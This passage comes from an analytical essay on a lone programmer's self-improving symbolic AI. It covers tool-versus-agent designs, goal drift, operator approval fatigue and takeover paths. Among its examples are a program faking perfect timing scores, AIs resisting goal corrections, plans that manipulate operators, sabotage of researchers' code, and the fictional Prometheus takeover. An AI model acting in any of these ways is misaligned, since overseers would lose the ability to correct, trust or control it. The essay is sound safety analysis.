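Whether the third step holds for "most" goals depends on how the goals are chosen. Programmers write programs to do useful work, usually for as long as possible, and most work of that kind goes better if the program stays on and has more computers. If goals were instead picked at random from all conceivable ones, it isn't obvious that survival would usually help, because for every goal that requires a program to keep running, there is another that requires the reverse, such as being switched off as soon as possible.

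Bostrom himself allows that an agent may not gather resources if it has no easy way to get or use them, or if it has rivals as strong as itself. A lone programmer's system could easily face such rivals, since it would probably start out in a world full of powerful trained networks.

A modest goal is less of a safeguard than it seems. An AI that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on using resources to check its count again and again, because each check slightly raises the probability of success. Bostrom specifies that this happens only if the extra checks have no downside that matters to the agent. If the programmer wrote a small penalty for every hour of computing into the goal, the benefit of another check would soon fall below the penalty. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, likewise defines the drives as tendencies that a system will have unless its designers explicitly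 counteract them, which requires the designers to think of each one.

All this assumes that the program can represent that it is a program, that it has an off switch, and that a person may use it. The tuner as first described represents loops and running times but has no concept of its author, so it could not make the calculation above. To do so, it would have to solve the problem of relevance well enough to pick out the few facts about the outside world that affect its goal. The third step therefore depends on premise 1 of the scenario, that symbolic techniques suffice for general ability. If that premise is false, an autonomous symbolic program can still do damage, as any faulty software can, but it is unlikely to defend itself.

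### When the author can no longer correct it

Omohundro thought that restrictions on self-modification would not hold for long. If changing its own code would serve a program's goal, the program would try to get around any block its author put on access to that code. Giving it an aversion to self-modification would not help much, because it could build a separate program to do the forbidden computing, or add a new layer of software on top of its code and modify only that. He thought it "a hopeless task" to stop such systems from improving themselves, and preferred to work on what they would do afterwards.

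Lenat gave EURISKO a small body of code that it could not modify, and this simple protection apparently worked. Yampolskiy expects that hiding or hardwiring a system's reward function, the part that scores its results, will work for early systems and those below human level. He expects it to backfire with superintelligent systems, which could break the protection, get someone else to break it, or put pressure on their designers. Nobody knows at what level between these the protection would fail, so a programmer who keeps making the program more capable will pass that point without knowing where it is.

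Software can act too fast for anyone to correct it, even if it doesn't resist correction. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010, to which rapid automated trading contributed. The trading programs acted before a supervisor could react. A lone programmer is worse placed than a trading firm because there are no colleagues to monitor the software overnight.

### A goal that the author can read

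Symbolic construction changes the second step most. Even the builders of a trained network cannot easily tell what goal it has learned. Salib describes an AI that learned to open chests with keys and was rewarded only for opening chests. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In a new environment with twice as many keys as chests, the AI still gathered all the keys before opening the last chest, because it had learned a goal that nobody wrote.

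The programmer can write the tuner's goal in a few lines of code, which the tuner uses to choose its actions. Anyone can read these lines, and the tuner can copy them exactly into its next version. This is an advantage over a neural network, but copying guarantees only that the text stays the same.

Suppose the author wrote that the tuner should reduce "running time", which has one meaning on the author's single computer. The tuner later learns to spread work across several machines. A program that took 60 seconds on one computer now finishes in 20 seconds on four, using 80 seconds of processor time in total. Elapsed time has fallen by 40 seconds, but processor time has risen by 20. The text does not specify which was meant, because the author never had to consider the difference.

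Yampolskiy calls the general problem an ontological crisis. A goal refers to things in the program's model of the world, and it may no longer fit when that model changes. A recursively self-improving program might replace its basic algorithm several times, and so could go through several such crises. Bostrom notes that an agent may have to translate its goal into its new model, and the goal's original meaning can also get lost in that translation.

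Rewriting other code can have the same effect. Suppose the author makes the goal read-only, but the goal calls a separate timing routine that the tuner may edit. To speed up the routine, the tuner makes it store the last reading and return that instead of checking the clock. Each test's start and finish times are now identical, so every program appears to take no time to run. The tuner gets a perfect score without changing the goal.

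The programmer can also protect the timing routine, then the code that compares outputs, then the language that runs both. Each addition makes the goal more secure but leaves less of the program for the software to improve.

Omohundro expected capable systems to take over this work themselves. Rewriting a system's goal would change everything it did afterwards, so the system has a strong reason to state its goal clearly and guard it. His example is an agent that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them through a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion. That change would be a disaster by the standard of the agent's original goal. He made the same argument about measurement. A chess robot whose utility function refers to the register that counts its wins can increase the number directly, but tampering with the register gains it nothing if the function refers to actual games won.

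Yampolskiy disputes that this settles the matter and considers the problem unsolved for self-improving systems above a certain level of ability. The tuner shows one difficulty, since its author meant actual running time but the program can act only on what its code measures.

Omohundro and Bostrom also list cases in which a system would have a reason to change its goals. A utility function may take up so much storage that the system benefits from deleting the parts that will probably never matter. An agent may adopt a goal of keeping promises, or of retaliating against anyone who harms it, and show others the new goal so that they believe its promises or threats. Bostrom adds agents whose final goals concern what their own goals should be.

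The order of events may matter more than these exceptions. A program can protect its goal only if it can predict how rewriting its own code will affect that goal. EURISKO could not do this, and an early seed AI probably couldn't either, so its goals are most likely to shift while it is still too weak to detect the change. Once it could protect a goal, it would protect whichever one it had by then, which might not be the one its author wrote.

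### Whether the program would avoid improving itself

The same difficulty gives a capable program a reason to be careful about improving itself. Like people, it cannot be sure that a stronger AI will share its goals. The economist Joshua Gans modeled this idea formally in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018).

In his model, every agent has a certain strength and can take everything that weaker agents own. An AI that makes paperclips starts with no strength but can use resources to gain some. If each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses up, the AI ends up taking everything.

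Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes a specialist in gaining power. Such a specialist would soon be stronger than the paperclip AI and would take its resources too, leaving it unable to make any paperclips. The paperclip AI therefore leaves the specialist off, since it can then make at least some. It would still switch on research specialists, which cannot seize anything. It would have to get its materials by trade, and people would be no worse off for its existence.

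The paperclip AI could tell the specialist to hand over whatever it gained. Gans replies that the specialist could never be certain it had gained enough, and would keep accumulating power in case it needed more. The specialist would be much like the AI that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips, and a penalty written into the specialist's goal might help in the same way.

Gans acknowledges that his result depends on the new AI being a separate agent. If an AI can improve itself and still commit to its original goal, the danger returns. This is a serious limitation for the lone-programmer scenario, because a seed AI such as the tuner does not need to switch on a separate agent to improve itself.

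Salib tries to close this gap by arguing that an AI that modifies itself faces the same risk. Suppose training an AI to make paperclips has instead given it the goal of bending metal. More training could produce a version that makes paperclips faster by casting them in moulds. That version would do better on the training objective but fail at the first version's goal, so the first version has a reason not to become it.

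Salib thinks that whether an AI acts on this reason depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and making sure that an improved version keeps its goals. He considers all six possible orders and thinks that recognising the risk is easiest, because most people can follow the argument, whereas only a few can advance AI research and nobody has worked out how to preserve an AI's goals. An AI that acquired the abilities in order of difficulty would not improve itself until it could do so safely. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs have any say in it. The rapid progress since 2024 hardly tests this prediction, because companies have been deciding whether to build stronger models.

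His argument is much weaker for a symbolic program. He accepts that an AI could find, read and copy an objective function that people wrote. The difficulty he sees is with goals that a network has learned, which are spread across billions of parameters, and he limits that claim to current machine learning methods. A program whose goal is a few lines of code avoids most of this problem, though what those lines refer to remains a concern.

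Copying a goal can also create a rival. If the goal is to maximise the paperclips "that I make", a second AI with the same goal will compete with the first for metal. Salib expects such goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. In symbolic code, the programmer can change "that I make" to "that anyone makes" in a minute.

The abilities also come in a different order. The tuner can improve itself without knowing that it is an agent or that a successor could have other goals, as EURISKO did. Salib argues that deliberate self-improvement requires this awareness, and he excludes tool-like systems that lack it. He allows that self-improvement could come before this awareness if it happened by accident, as a matter of course, or in pursuit of another goal. A lone programmer would design it to happen as a matter of course. Salib rates the danger in that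 case as moderate or high, and expects the AI to pause once it recognises the risk, at roughly human level. But a symbolic program might be far better than any person at programming and still not understand its own situation, in which case it would not pause at human level.

Even a program that does understand the risk can make some improvements safely. It can move to a faster chip, add memory, or replace a sorting routine with one that provably gives the same output. A Gödel machine would need a proof for every rewrite. Salib agrees that better hardware is a fairly low-risk improvement, but objects that getting it might mean building a chip factory, which people would notice, and that a mind running thousands of times faster could develop new priorities. However, the program could rent computers instead of building a factory, and the second objection is more plausible for a copy of a human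 brain than for a program with a written goal.

The program could also test a new version before switching to it. The tuner could give both versions the same thousand past decisions and investigate any difference. This would catch large changes in the program's goal but could miss one that only mattered in a new situation. By the time that situation arose, the new version would have no reason to restore the old one.

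Simple goals should be easier to preserve when a program rewrites itself. Suppose that each term in a goal has a 99% chance of keeping its meaning through a rewrite, independently of the others. A goal with three terms would survive intact 97% of the time, and one with a hundred terms only 37% of the time. These figures are invented, and even "paperclip" can turn out to be a complicated idea. But if the pattern holds, caution about rewrites will slow a program with a rich and humane goal much more than one that counts paperclips. Being able to preserve its goals also does nothing to make a program's goals good for people.

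Finally, an AI also takes a risk by not improving itself. If its author plans to delete it next week, or a stronger rival is about to appear, it loses little by gambling on an improved version that will probably share its goal. Salib thinks that AIs could avoid such races by showing each other their code, and might even stop people from building stronger systems by corrupting data or adding bugs to researchers' programs. An AI that used such sabotage to avoid having to improve itself would already be acting against its author.

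### When the program does what its creator wanted

An autonomous program can also turn out well for its author. Bostrom points out that if designers are competent enough to give a system a stable goal, people can predict that it will pursue that goal, and that a more intelligent system will pursue it more resourcefully. The aims that make a badly directed program dangerous would then work in the author's favour. The tuner would protect its goal against tampering, seek more computing power within the limits the author had written, and produce faster software by morning.

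The more a program can affect, the more accurate its goal has to be. If the tuner works only on its author's own files, a poorly specified goal wastes some electricity. Sotala and Yampolskiy consider whether a system powerful enough to reshape society could respect most human values rather than all of them. Cultures have valued very different things, so a small core might be enough. They also give Yudkowsky's reply that leaving out even one value could be terrible. For example, an AI that understood everything about happiness except the value of novelty might fill the solar system with minds that repeat a single perfect experience forever.

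Getting the program to adopt the right goal once is enough only if the author never needs to revise it. Suppose the author writes a goal in March, the program adopts it exactly, and in June the author notices that something is missing. The correction would interfere with the March goal, so the program has the same reason to resist it as it would have to resist a malicious change.

The programmer could instead write a goal that refers to their current wishes, so that the program's goal changes when they change their mind. The program then has to work out what those wishes are, and it has a reason to carry them out even when doing so harms other people.

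## When the operator controls the software

A programmer can avoid many of these problems by never letting the program act. Suppose the tuner searches as before and finds a faster version of some program. It prints the proposed change, the time this should save and a few alternatives, then stops without installing anything. The programmer reads the list and decides what to install.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called an AI of this kind a tool. In May 2012 he criticised the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, for neglecting the idea. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of that part of his critique, compares a tool with an agent. Both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the data they already have. The tool then shows a person the result, including the action's likely consequences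 and other high-scoring actions, while the agent carries the action out.

His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings, pick another or decide not to go. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023) treats his account as the first statement of the distinction, but in 1998 Billy Brown had already proposed building "a very powerful tool" instead of a seed AI.

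A tool is easy to confuse with an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Karnofsky found that writers used "oracle" for two designs that, unlike a tool, have lasting goals. One is an agent with its own goals, whose keepers confine it and let it only answer questions. The other has the goal of answering helpfully, which its designers have to specify very carefully.

If an oracle's goal is to get as many answers right as possible over its lifetime, and it gets 99% of easy questions right but only 60% of hard ones, it has a reason to steer its users towards easy questions. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* takes this risk from Bostrom. Google Maps, by contrast, scores routes only for the present journey, so the score does not depend on later ones.

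### The case for tools

Karnofsky expected general AI to be a tool by default, because practically all the software he knew could run as one. Even Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could display its best answers with a score for each. He also suspected, without great confidence, that intelligence always involves scoring possible actions before taking any. If the code keeps those steps separate from the action, a programmer can leave the action out. Hand-written symbolic code suits this well, because its author decides where each step begins and ends.

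He thinks a tool is safer because a badly written goal produces only a bad suggestion. In Bengio's example, an AI told to fix climate change designs a virus that kills much of humanity. A tool would list the virus as an option, and its operator would reject it and rewrite the goal.

Karnofsky also argued that a tool could improve itself for a set number of rounds, or up to a set level of ability, and the result would still be a tool. If it needed more data, it could recommend what people should collect. He conceded that somebody might release an agent in a race for power, but someone who ignored ordinary caution would probably ignore any theory of safe goals too. His remedy was security that stopped people from launching such systems. This would do little to stop a lone programmer, who owns the only copy and would have to enforce the security against themselves.

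### Scoring a plan and explaining it

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, denied that tools were the norm. Computers reallocate memory without the user's approval, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People overestimate how much software waits for their approval because that is the software they see. Later events support him. The physicist Anthony Aguirre noted in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the major AI companies had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". But a lone programmer can build whichever form they like, so industry habits matter less here than whether a tool would be safe.

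Yudkowsky thought the simple English description left out most of the work. A general planner cannot examine every possible plan, so the plan it finds depends on its shortcuts as well as its goal. To do better than people, it may also have to do original research. He gave the example of Rubik's Cube, where researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a computer method that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A tool that could outdo them would have to invent algorithms and write its own code. It would also need a model of the world, a grasp of what its user wanted, and a way to explain its plans.

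The explanation is a problem because a program can score either a plan or the effect of showing the plan to someone. Suppose the operator asks how to make money. Plan X would earn $100,000, but the operator is only 20% likely to carry it out. Plan Y would earn $60,000, and the operator is 90% likely to carry it out. A program that scores plans by what they would earn if carried out ranks X first. A program that scores the effect of displaying them values X at $20,000 and Y at $54,000, so it recommends Y. But if a misleading description of X would make the operator 80% likely to carry it out, displaying that description is worth $80,000, and the program will choose it even without a separate goal of deceiving anyone.

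In the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky specified that a fixed routine, with no goal of its own, should display the plan and answer questions about it. That would remove the reward for misleading descriptions. But a fixed routine may not be able to explain a superhuman plan. If someone asks why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a move, the complete answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations, so something has to select which parts to show.

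The programmer could have the tool choose whichever explanation gives its user the most accurate beliefs, but then it is optimising the user's state of mind. Yudkowsky gives a reader's example of how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program, having predicted that the patient will respond by taking their own life, replies that death is certain and near. The suicide makes the forecast accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

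Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on AI risk, developed this objection in *Tools versus agents*. A superintelligent tool's best plan would probably be something like a long list of commands to type, so the operator would have to judge it from a summary. If the rule for writing summaries counts a summary as good when people later agree that it was, a plan that alters people's minds until they agree scores perfectly. The rule therefore has to be designed as carefully as an agent's goal. The operator also can't choose the rule by comparing sample summaries without knowing what they summarize.

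Armstrong added that a tool would favour plans that nobody stops halfway. If a plan began by killing people one at a time, the tool's operators would notice and abandon it, so it would score badly, while a plan whose harm appeared only at the end could score well. He concluded that a tool was slightly safer than a free agent, "but not by much".

Some of his readers replied that he had assumed an AI whose reasoning nobody could read. This reply is stronger for a symbolic tool than for a trained network, since every change the tuner proposes comes from a rule its author can look up. Readable symbols also help with an objection Yudkowsky made to Karnofsky's proposal when they were discussing AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI combines a vast number of programs that predict what it will sense next, and nobody knows what the symbols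 inside those programs refer to, whereas the tuner's author knows what "loop" refers to. That advantage shrinks if the tuner starts inventing concepts, because someone must then interpret them, as Lenat did when he recognised AM's rows of identical tokens as numbers.

### Pressure to remove the operator

Gwern argues that agents will tend to replace tools for economic reasons. If human supervision takes half the time of every trading decision, speeding up everything else can at most double the program's speed, and a rival without a supervisor will win. In chess contests where people teamed up with programs, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. From around 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

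This argument depends on competition, and a lone operator who sells nothing can leave the tuner idle over the weekend. But supervision still takes time. If the operator spends ten minutes reviewing each proposed rewrite and works eight hours a day, 10,000 rewrites take 208 working days. If automatic tests take a minute each, the tuner can get through the same number unsupervised in a week. The time saved makes it tempting to skip the reviews even without a rival. An operator who believes that a large company is about to build something similar also has a competitive reason to hurry.

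Gwern's other argument, which does not depend on a market, is that an agent should learn more from the same resources because it can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run next and how long to think about each problem. For example, a medical trial that adjusts as results come in can often finish with a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial needs. An agent can also do whatever a tool does, by taking no action except answering.

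A program can gain much of this advantage without making decisions about the outside world. The tuner can choose its own test programs and run them on an isolated computer, and still leave installation to its author. It would then be less like Google Maps, and Gwern warns that a planner inside a tool could discover dangerous instrumental goals and act on them. But isolated experiments provide most of the evidence needed for work on code. They reveal much less about how people will react, since testing that requires people. A pure tool would therefore be at the greatest disadvantage in politics and business.

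Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) added that a tool might recommend that it be made an agent. The best plan within someone's means uses those means well, and the most powerful of them may be the tool itself. If the tuner's author asked it how to save the most computing time over the next year, it might correctly answer that the author should let it install its own changes.

One reader objected that a person can give a tool a limited task and tell it to stop afterwards. Armstrong replied that the tool can present a plan that would turn it into an agent, and then stop. His argument also applies to a lone operator. The operator can refuse such a plan if it is obvious, or avoid it by asking narrow questions, such as which of two versions runs faster. Neither precaution works when the operator asks a broad question and cannot follow the answer.

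### Plans the operator cannot judge

The case for tool-like AI assumes that a person can recognise a bad plan, but in this scenario the program becomes more capable than that person. How much protection remains depends on what the operator asks for.

Finding two factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can check in a minute that 83 × 97 equals 8,051. For numbers with hundreds of digits, the difference in effort is enormous. The operator can safely accept factors from a program they do not trust at all, because the multiplication is just as easy however clever the program is. Formal proofs have much the same advantage, since a small proof-checking program can test every step, however the tool found them.

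Other outputs are harder to check:

| Output | How the operator can check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Factors of a number | Multiply them | Almost nothing |
| A formal proof | Run a proof checker | Whether the theorem says what the operator meant |
| A faster program | Compare results and times on test inputs | Inputs that nobody tried |
| A protein for use as a drug | Make a small amount and test it in a laboratory, then in trials | Rare or slow side effects |
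| A political strategy | Carry it out | Harm that appears too late to undo |

Yudkowsky used the protein as an example of an answer that people would have to take on faith, since nobody can tell by reading a DNA sequence that the protein it encodes will fold as promised. Experiments can still test that claim on a small scale before anyone depends on it. A political strategy cannot be tested this way, because its success depends on how millions of people respond, the operator cannot run the same election twice, and nobody will know what would have happened without it. The operator can check the plan's facts and arithmetic, but not the judgement that connects them.

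Readable rules are of limited help in checking a long chain of reasoning. Suppose a symbolic tool reaches its recommendation in ten million steps, each of which its programmer can understand in one second. Reading them all would take 347 eight-hour days, so the programmer could inspect any part of the reasoning but would have to trust most of it.

The operator could rely on the tool's record instead. But if 1% of its suggestions were harmful, the first 300 would still have about a 5% chance of all being harmless. A self-improving tool may also have changed since it made those suggestions. Gwern adds that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, so some of the recorded successes may be unnoticed failures.

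One of Armstrong's readers suggested using a simpler AI to monitor the more powerful one, and an even simpler one to monitor the monitor. A large organisation could have separate teams write the monitors, but a lone programmer would write them all and would probably build the same misunderstandings into each.

A better option is to ask only for outputs that are easy to check. Another reader proposed an AI that receives some axioms and a mathematical statement, returns a proof or disproof, and then resets. It would know too little about the world to plan anything in it. Someone else pointed out that it would also be limited to abstract mathematics until people gave it some physics, and that it could become dangerous once it knew about the Earth and its inhabitants. A lone operator without competitors is in the best position to accept such limits. However, an output that is easy to check can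 still be harmful. For example, the operator can check a program for breaking into computers by testing it on a spare machine.

### One person with a tool that works

If the break-in program works, the tool has done what its operator wanted. Martin (2024), in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, uses "misuse" for risks that come from human decisions rather than from an AI acting against its operators. One such risk is that automated research could let terrorist groups, or even individuals, develop extremely destructive weapons quickly and in secret.

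In one of Martin's scenarios, "Authoritarian Pivotal Act", a company secretly develops a superintelligence that does what the company wants. Its leaders fear that a rival could do the same, so they use it to dominate the economy, disable the world's armed forces and set up a world government, which becomes permanent and oppressive. Many people would find their initial motive, preventing somebody else's dangerous AI, respectable. A lone programmer could reason the same way and would have no colleague to disagree.

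Martin rates the plausibility of AI-enabled totalitarianism as low and its severity as moderate to high. War rates higher, with moderate plausibility and high severity. Martin bases these ratings on "initial intuition and judgement". He considers totalitarianism implausible partly because totalitarian states have been rare and there is little evidence that AI would give them an extreme advantage. He also assumes that AI advances over several years, with human organisations as the main actors. A lone programmer with the world's only superintelligent tool would have an extreme advantage by definition, and might gain it suddenly. The low rating is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the scenario occurred, though the scenario itself may be very unlikely.

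Much would depend on the operator's character. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, observe that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits contributed to some of history's greatest catastrophes. They argue that malevolent people with access to transformative AI could endanger humanity's survival or cause enormous suffering. Martin considers takeovers by malevolent people the most damaging kind, though not the most likely.

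Past dictators needed soldiers, police officers and clerks, any of whom could refuse an order. A tool's operator also needs helpers, because the tool only produces plans, but they don't have to know what they are helping with.

A 2025 article on the news site Decrypt describes a lone developer who keeps a superintelligence called Synthesis private. The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017), excerpted in Nautilus, tells a similar story about a secret team, the Omegas, who keep an AI named Prometheus confined and consult it as "the perfect oracle". They fear a breakout, so they refuse to build robotic factories that Prometheus could control. Instead, they hire scientists at several sites and give them Prometheus's research reports, pretending that researchers at the other sites wrote them.

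Lawyers hide that the Omegas own the companies that grow out of this research. The Omegas use money from their other media businesses to pay for free news channels, which first earn people's trust and then, about two years after Prometheus's launch, start to persuade them. Politicians selected by Prometheus win elections. A charitable alliance gradually takes over the work of governments, until a single power runs the planet. Most of the people who bring this about are doing ordinary jobs, and polls show that most voters think their lives are improving.

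The story is fiction, so it shows how such a takeover might work, not how likely it is. The Omegas have advantages that one person would lack, including a team and a large media business. Besides displaying plans, Prometheus monitors the internet and files patents through proxies.

Even a well-meaning operator would be a problem. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) argues that a future under a small group of unelected people would be bad "even if we are materially well off". Nobody could vote the operator out or force them to correct a mistake. A tool also works for anyone who can use it, so it would give a thief, a blackmailer or an heir the same power as its author.

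Better control over the software makes the program less likely to act against its operator, but it also makes the operator more powerful, so it does not reduce every risk. Aguirre argued in a later essay that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". If he is right, someone who released an autonomous superintelligence would soon lose control of events, while the owner of a working tool would keep it.

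Martin suggests limiting access to advanced systems, making their use more transparent, and strengthening the checks on company boards and heads of state. These measures all depend on someone other than the user being able to refuse access or see what is happening. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that people can already use and adapt open AI models privately, outside any regulatory regime. A symbolic program on its author's own computer would be even more private, because nobody else would have a copy.

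### Building tools on purpose

Aguirre argues more broadly for building tools instead of autonomous general systems. He defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and wants governments to prevent such systems. Tools lack at least one of these properties. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable, and the Go program AlphaGo is very capable but narrow. He thinks people would lose surprisingly little by stopping at tools, because scientists and doctors could use powerful ones to achieve most of what people hope to get from AGI.

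His definition of a tool is looser than Karnofsky's because it allows some autonomy, but he asks for evidence that the system will stay within its limits. Its developers should be able to state the probability of a given failure and justify that figure. The strongest justification would be a mathematical proof of some property, such as that a person can always shut the program down. Researchers can already prove simple properties of short programs. This favours the lone symbolic programmer, whose program may start out short enough for such a proof, though each rewrite would need a new proof.

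Aguirre also wants people to build complex systems from separate parts that they can monitor and understand. He cites the engineer Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model as a detailed version of this idea. In Drexler's model, general ability comes from many services with limited tasks, and some of these services develop new ones. Improvement happens across the whole development process, so no single program has to rewrite itself into a superintelligence. But one person would find it hard to build and supervise so many services, even with coding agents.

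Aguirre's proposed laws would mostly not cover a lone programmer. He would require developers to report models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, or that run at more than 10¹⁸ operations per second, which is roughly the output of 1,000 data-centre chips. Byrnes's estimate implies a training run of about 2 × 10²² operations, far below the training threshold, and a symbolic program might need no training run.

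Aguirre's liability rules don't depend on computing power. They would make developers responsible for any harm from systems that combine all three properties, with lighter treatment for systems that are weak, narrow or passive. A superintelligent tool that only displayed plans might qualify as passive, although its owner could do enormous damage with it. Aguirre partly allows for this by suggesting closer scrutiny of especially risky systems, such as an expert virology system, even if they are narrow and passive. He also admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. In the tuner, for example, the programmer would only have to replace the line that prints a change with one that installs it.

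## Mixed cases and whose goals are served

Suppose the programmer does replace that line, and the tuner begins to install its own changes without anyone's approval. This changes who chooses the actions, but it doesn't change the tuner's goal or whose goals the actions serve.

A person can also make every decision and still serve the wrong goal. Suppose the tuner only prints suggestions, but scores them by speed alone. It suggests deleting a check that keeps one program from overwriting old files. The author has forgotten what the check is for and installs the change. The change serves the tuner's scoring rule, which left out something the author cared about.

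*Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a fully autonomous AI could have the goal of doing what a particular person wants. No human being works like that, but the idea is not contradictory. According to the post, people often mix up the two questions by assuming that a weak AI can follow one person's instructions, while a strong one with goals of its own must either share human values or be misaligned.

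Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, also treat intention separately from action. They sort the ways AI could lead to the deaths of almost everyone by whether anybody intended to kill and, if so, whether the intention lay with a state, another institution, individuals or the AI itself. In their story about states, governments program "red lines" into fleets of drones, which attack on their own when a rival crosses one. The intention is the governments' even though the drones choose the actions. In their story where nobody intends to kill, politicians promise to follow the advice of AI systems, and people still formally decide while the economy gradually stops serving them.

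Combining the two questions gives six outcomes:

| | Aligned with the creator | Not aligned with the creator |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The software does what its author wants without asking, even if this harms others | The software pursues something else and resists correction once it can |
| Tool | The operator gets good advice and alone decides how to use it | The operator follows advice that leads to results they did not want |
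| Hybrid | The person and the program work towards the same ends, and the person checks less and less | The person keeps approving actions that serve something else |

The middle column includes outcomes that are bad for everyone else. For example, Critch and Tsimerman's category for individuals covers small groups of people who intend to kill and have AI assistants to help them.

### Misalignment in a tool without goals

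Calling a tool misaligned may seem odd, since it has no goals that could conflict with anyone's. The *Conflating* post argues that language models, which it classes as tools, cannot be aligned in the original sense of having goals that match humanity's, because they do not explicitly represent goals.

Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users*, argues that a tool "implicitly reflects the values and needs of the programmer", whereas a truly autonomous system would have its own. He holds that true autonomy requires a system to maintain and define itself as a living organism does. By that standard, every existing program is a tool. But a tool can reflect its programmer's code without reflecting the programmer's values. EURISKO's rule H59, which took credit for other rules' discoveries, scored well under the system Lenat wrote without doing anything he wanted.

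Defining a tool's misalignment by its results is more useful. A tool is misaligned with its operator if its top suggestions differ systematically from the ones the operator would choose with full knowledge of the consequences. "Systematically" excludes ordinary error. If the tuner records a wrong running time because the computer was busy, it can measure again. If its score leaves something out, more computing makes the problem worse. The fastest of 20 possible changes may be a harmless reordering of a loop, but 20,000 changes probably include a faster one that skips a safety check, and the tuner will rank that one first.

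A misaligned tool does nothing to stop its author from correcting the score. The harm depends on how many of its suggestions the author has already followed.

### Ways of sharing control

In the hybrid case, a person and a program can share control in several ways.

In a hybrid, the person may set the goals and leave the actions to the program. The original goal may also come from a person in the autonomous case, but in a hybrid the person keeps choosing the goals. For example, the author might give the tuner a new task every morning and cancel the old one. If the author writes a single goal and never returns to it, the tuner is autonomous.

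The programmer may also hand over some areas completely and keep control of the rest. For example, the tuner might install anything in a folder of test programs but leave the programmer's accounts alone.

In another mixed case, the program proposes each action and the person routinely approves it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of its requests to carry out individual actions but rejected 39% of the whole plans it presented.

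Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people were careless. An experiment gives more reason to think they were. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and replaced the text of one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

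The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer protecting years of work. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing human approval with an automatic check. Even so, the decline within a session suggests that repetition makes people less attentive.

### The same code with different permissions

Suppose the tuner examines a program that archives its author's photographs. After copying each file, the program reads the copy back to make sure it is intact. The tuner finds that deleting this step would save four hours a week. None of its test inputs includes a damaged copy, so the old and new outputs match, and the change gets a high score.

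What happens next depends on one line of the tuner's code, which sets its permissions:

| Permission | What the tuner does with the change | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Print | Adds it to a list for the author to study in the morning | Tool |
| Ask | Shows a yes-or-no request, the sixtieth that evening | Hybrid |
| Listed folders | Installs it if the author has handed over that folder, and otherwise prints it | Hybrid |
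| Daily goal | Installs it because the author asked that morning for a faster archive | Hybrid |
| Always | Installs it under a goal that the author wrote a year ago | Autonomous |

The tuner uses the same search and scoring in every row, and it is equally misaligned in each, because the author wants the photographs to survive. The permission only determines whether a person has a chance to catch the problem.

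The "ask" setting makes the tuner a tool if the author studies every change, but the tuner becomes a hybrid once the author's answers stop depending on what is in the requests. The author could test this by having a friend insert a change that nobody should accept, much as the research firm did with its testers. Most of those testers approved the dangerous command, so for them the agent was no longer just a tool.

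A hybrid becomes autonomous when removing the person would not change what the program does. Under "Ask", this happens once the author says yes to everything. Under "Daily goal", it happens when the author asks the tuner each morning what the goal should be and types in the answer.

"Listed folders" can fail less visibly. Suppose the author lets the tuner change a folder of shared routines, and the archive program uses one of them to check its copies. The tuner can then remove the check without touching the archive's own folder. It stays within its permissions but changes something the author meant to control.

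Restoring the original permission turns an autonomous tuner back into a tool, as long as the author can still change that line and the tuner cannot. If the tuner can edit its own permissions, it is autonomous under all five settings, because it can remove any restriction that lowers its score.

### Whether the division of control lasts

In 2023, O’Connell, Ishan and colleagues, in *Paths to failure*, argued that shared control tends to end with the program in charge. They define a "man-machine-system" as one or more people consistently working with one or more AIs towards a specific goal. Their examples are a corporation that tries to maximise its value to shareholders and a state that seeks global power, but one programmer with one program also fits the definition. Their argument for what they call "takeover from within" has five steps:

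1. People provide the goals, the understanding of the world and the strategy, while the AI provides particular superhuman skills, such as hacking or manipulation.
2. The AI becomes more capable, and the people do not.
3. The people rely on it for more and more decisions, either willingly or because it manipulates them.
4. They become figureheads who do whatever it tells them.
5. The system no longer needs them, and what remains is an autonomous AI.

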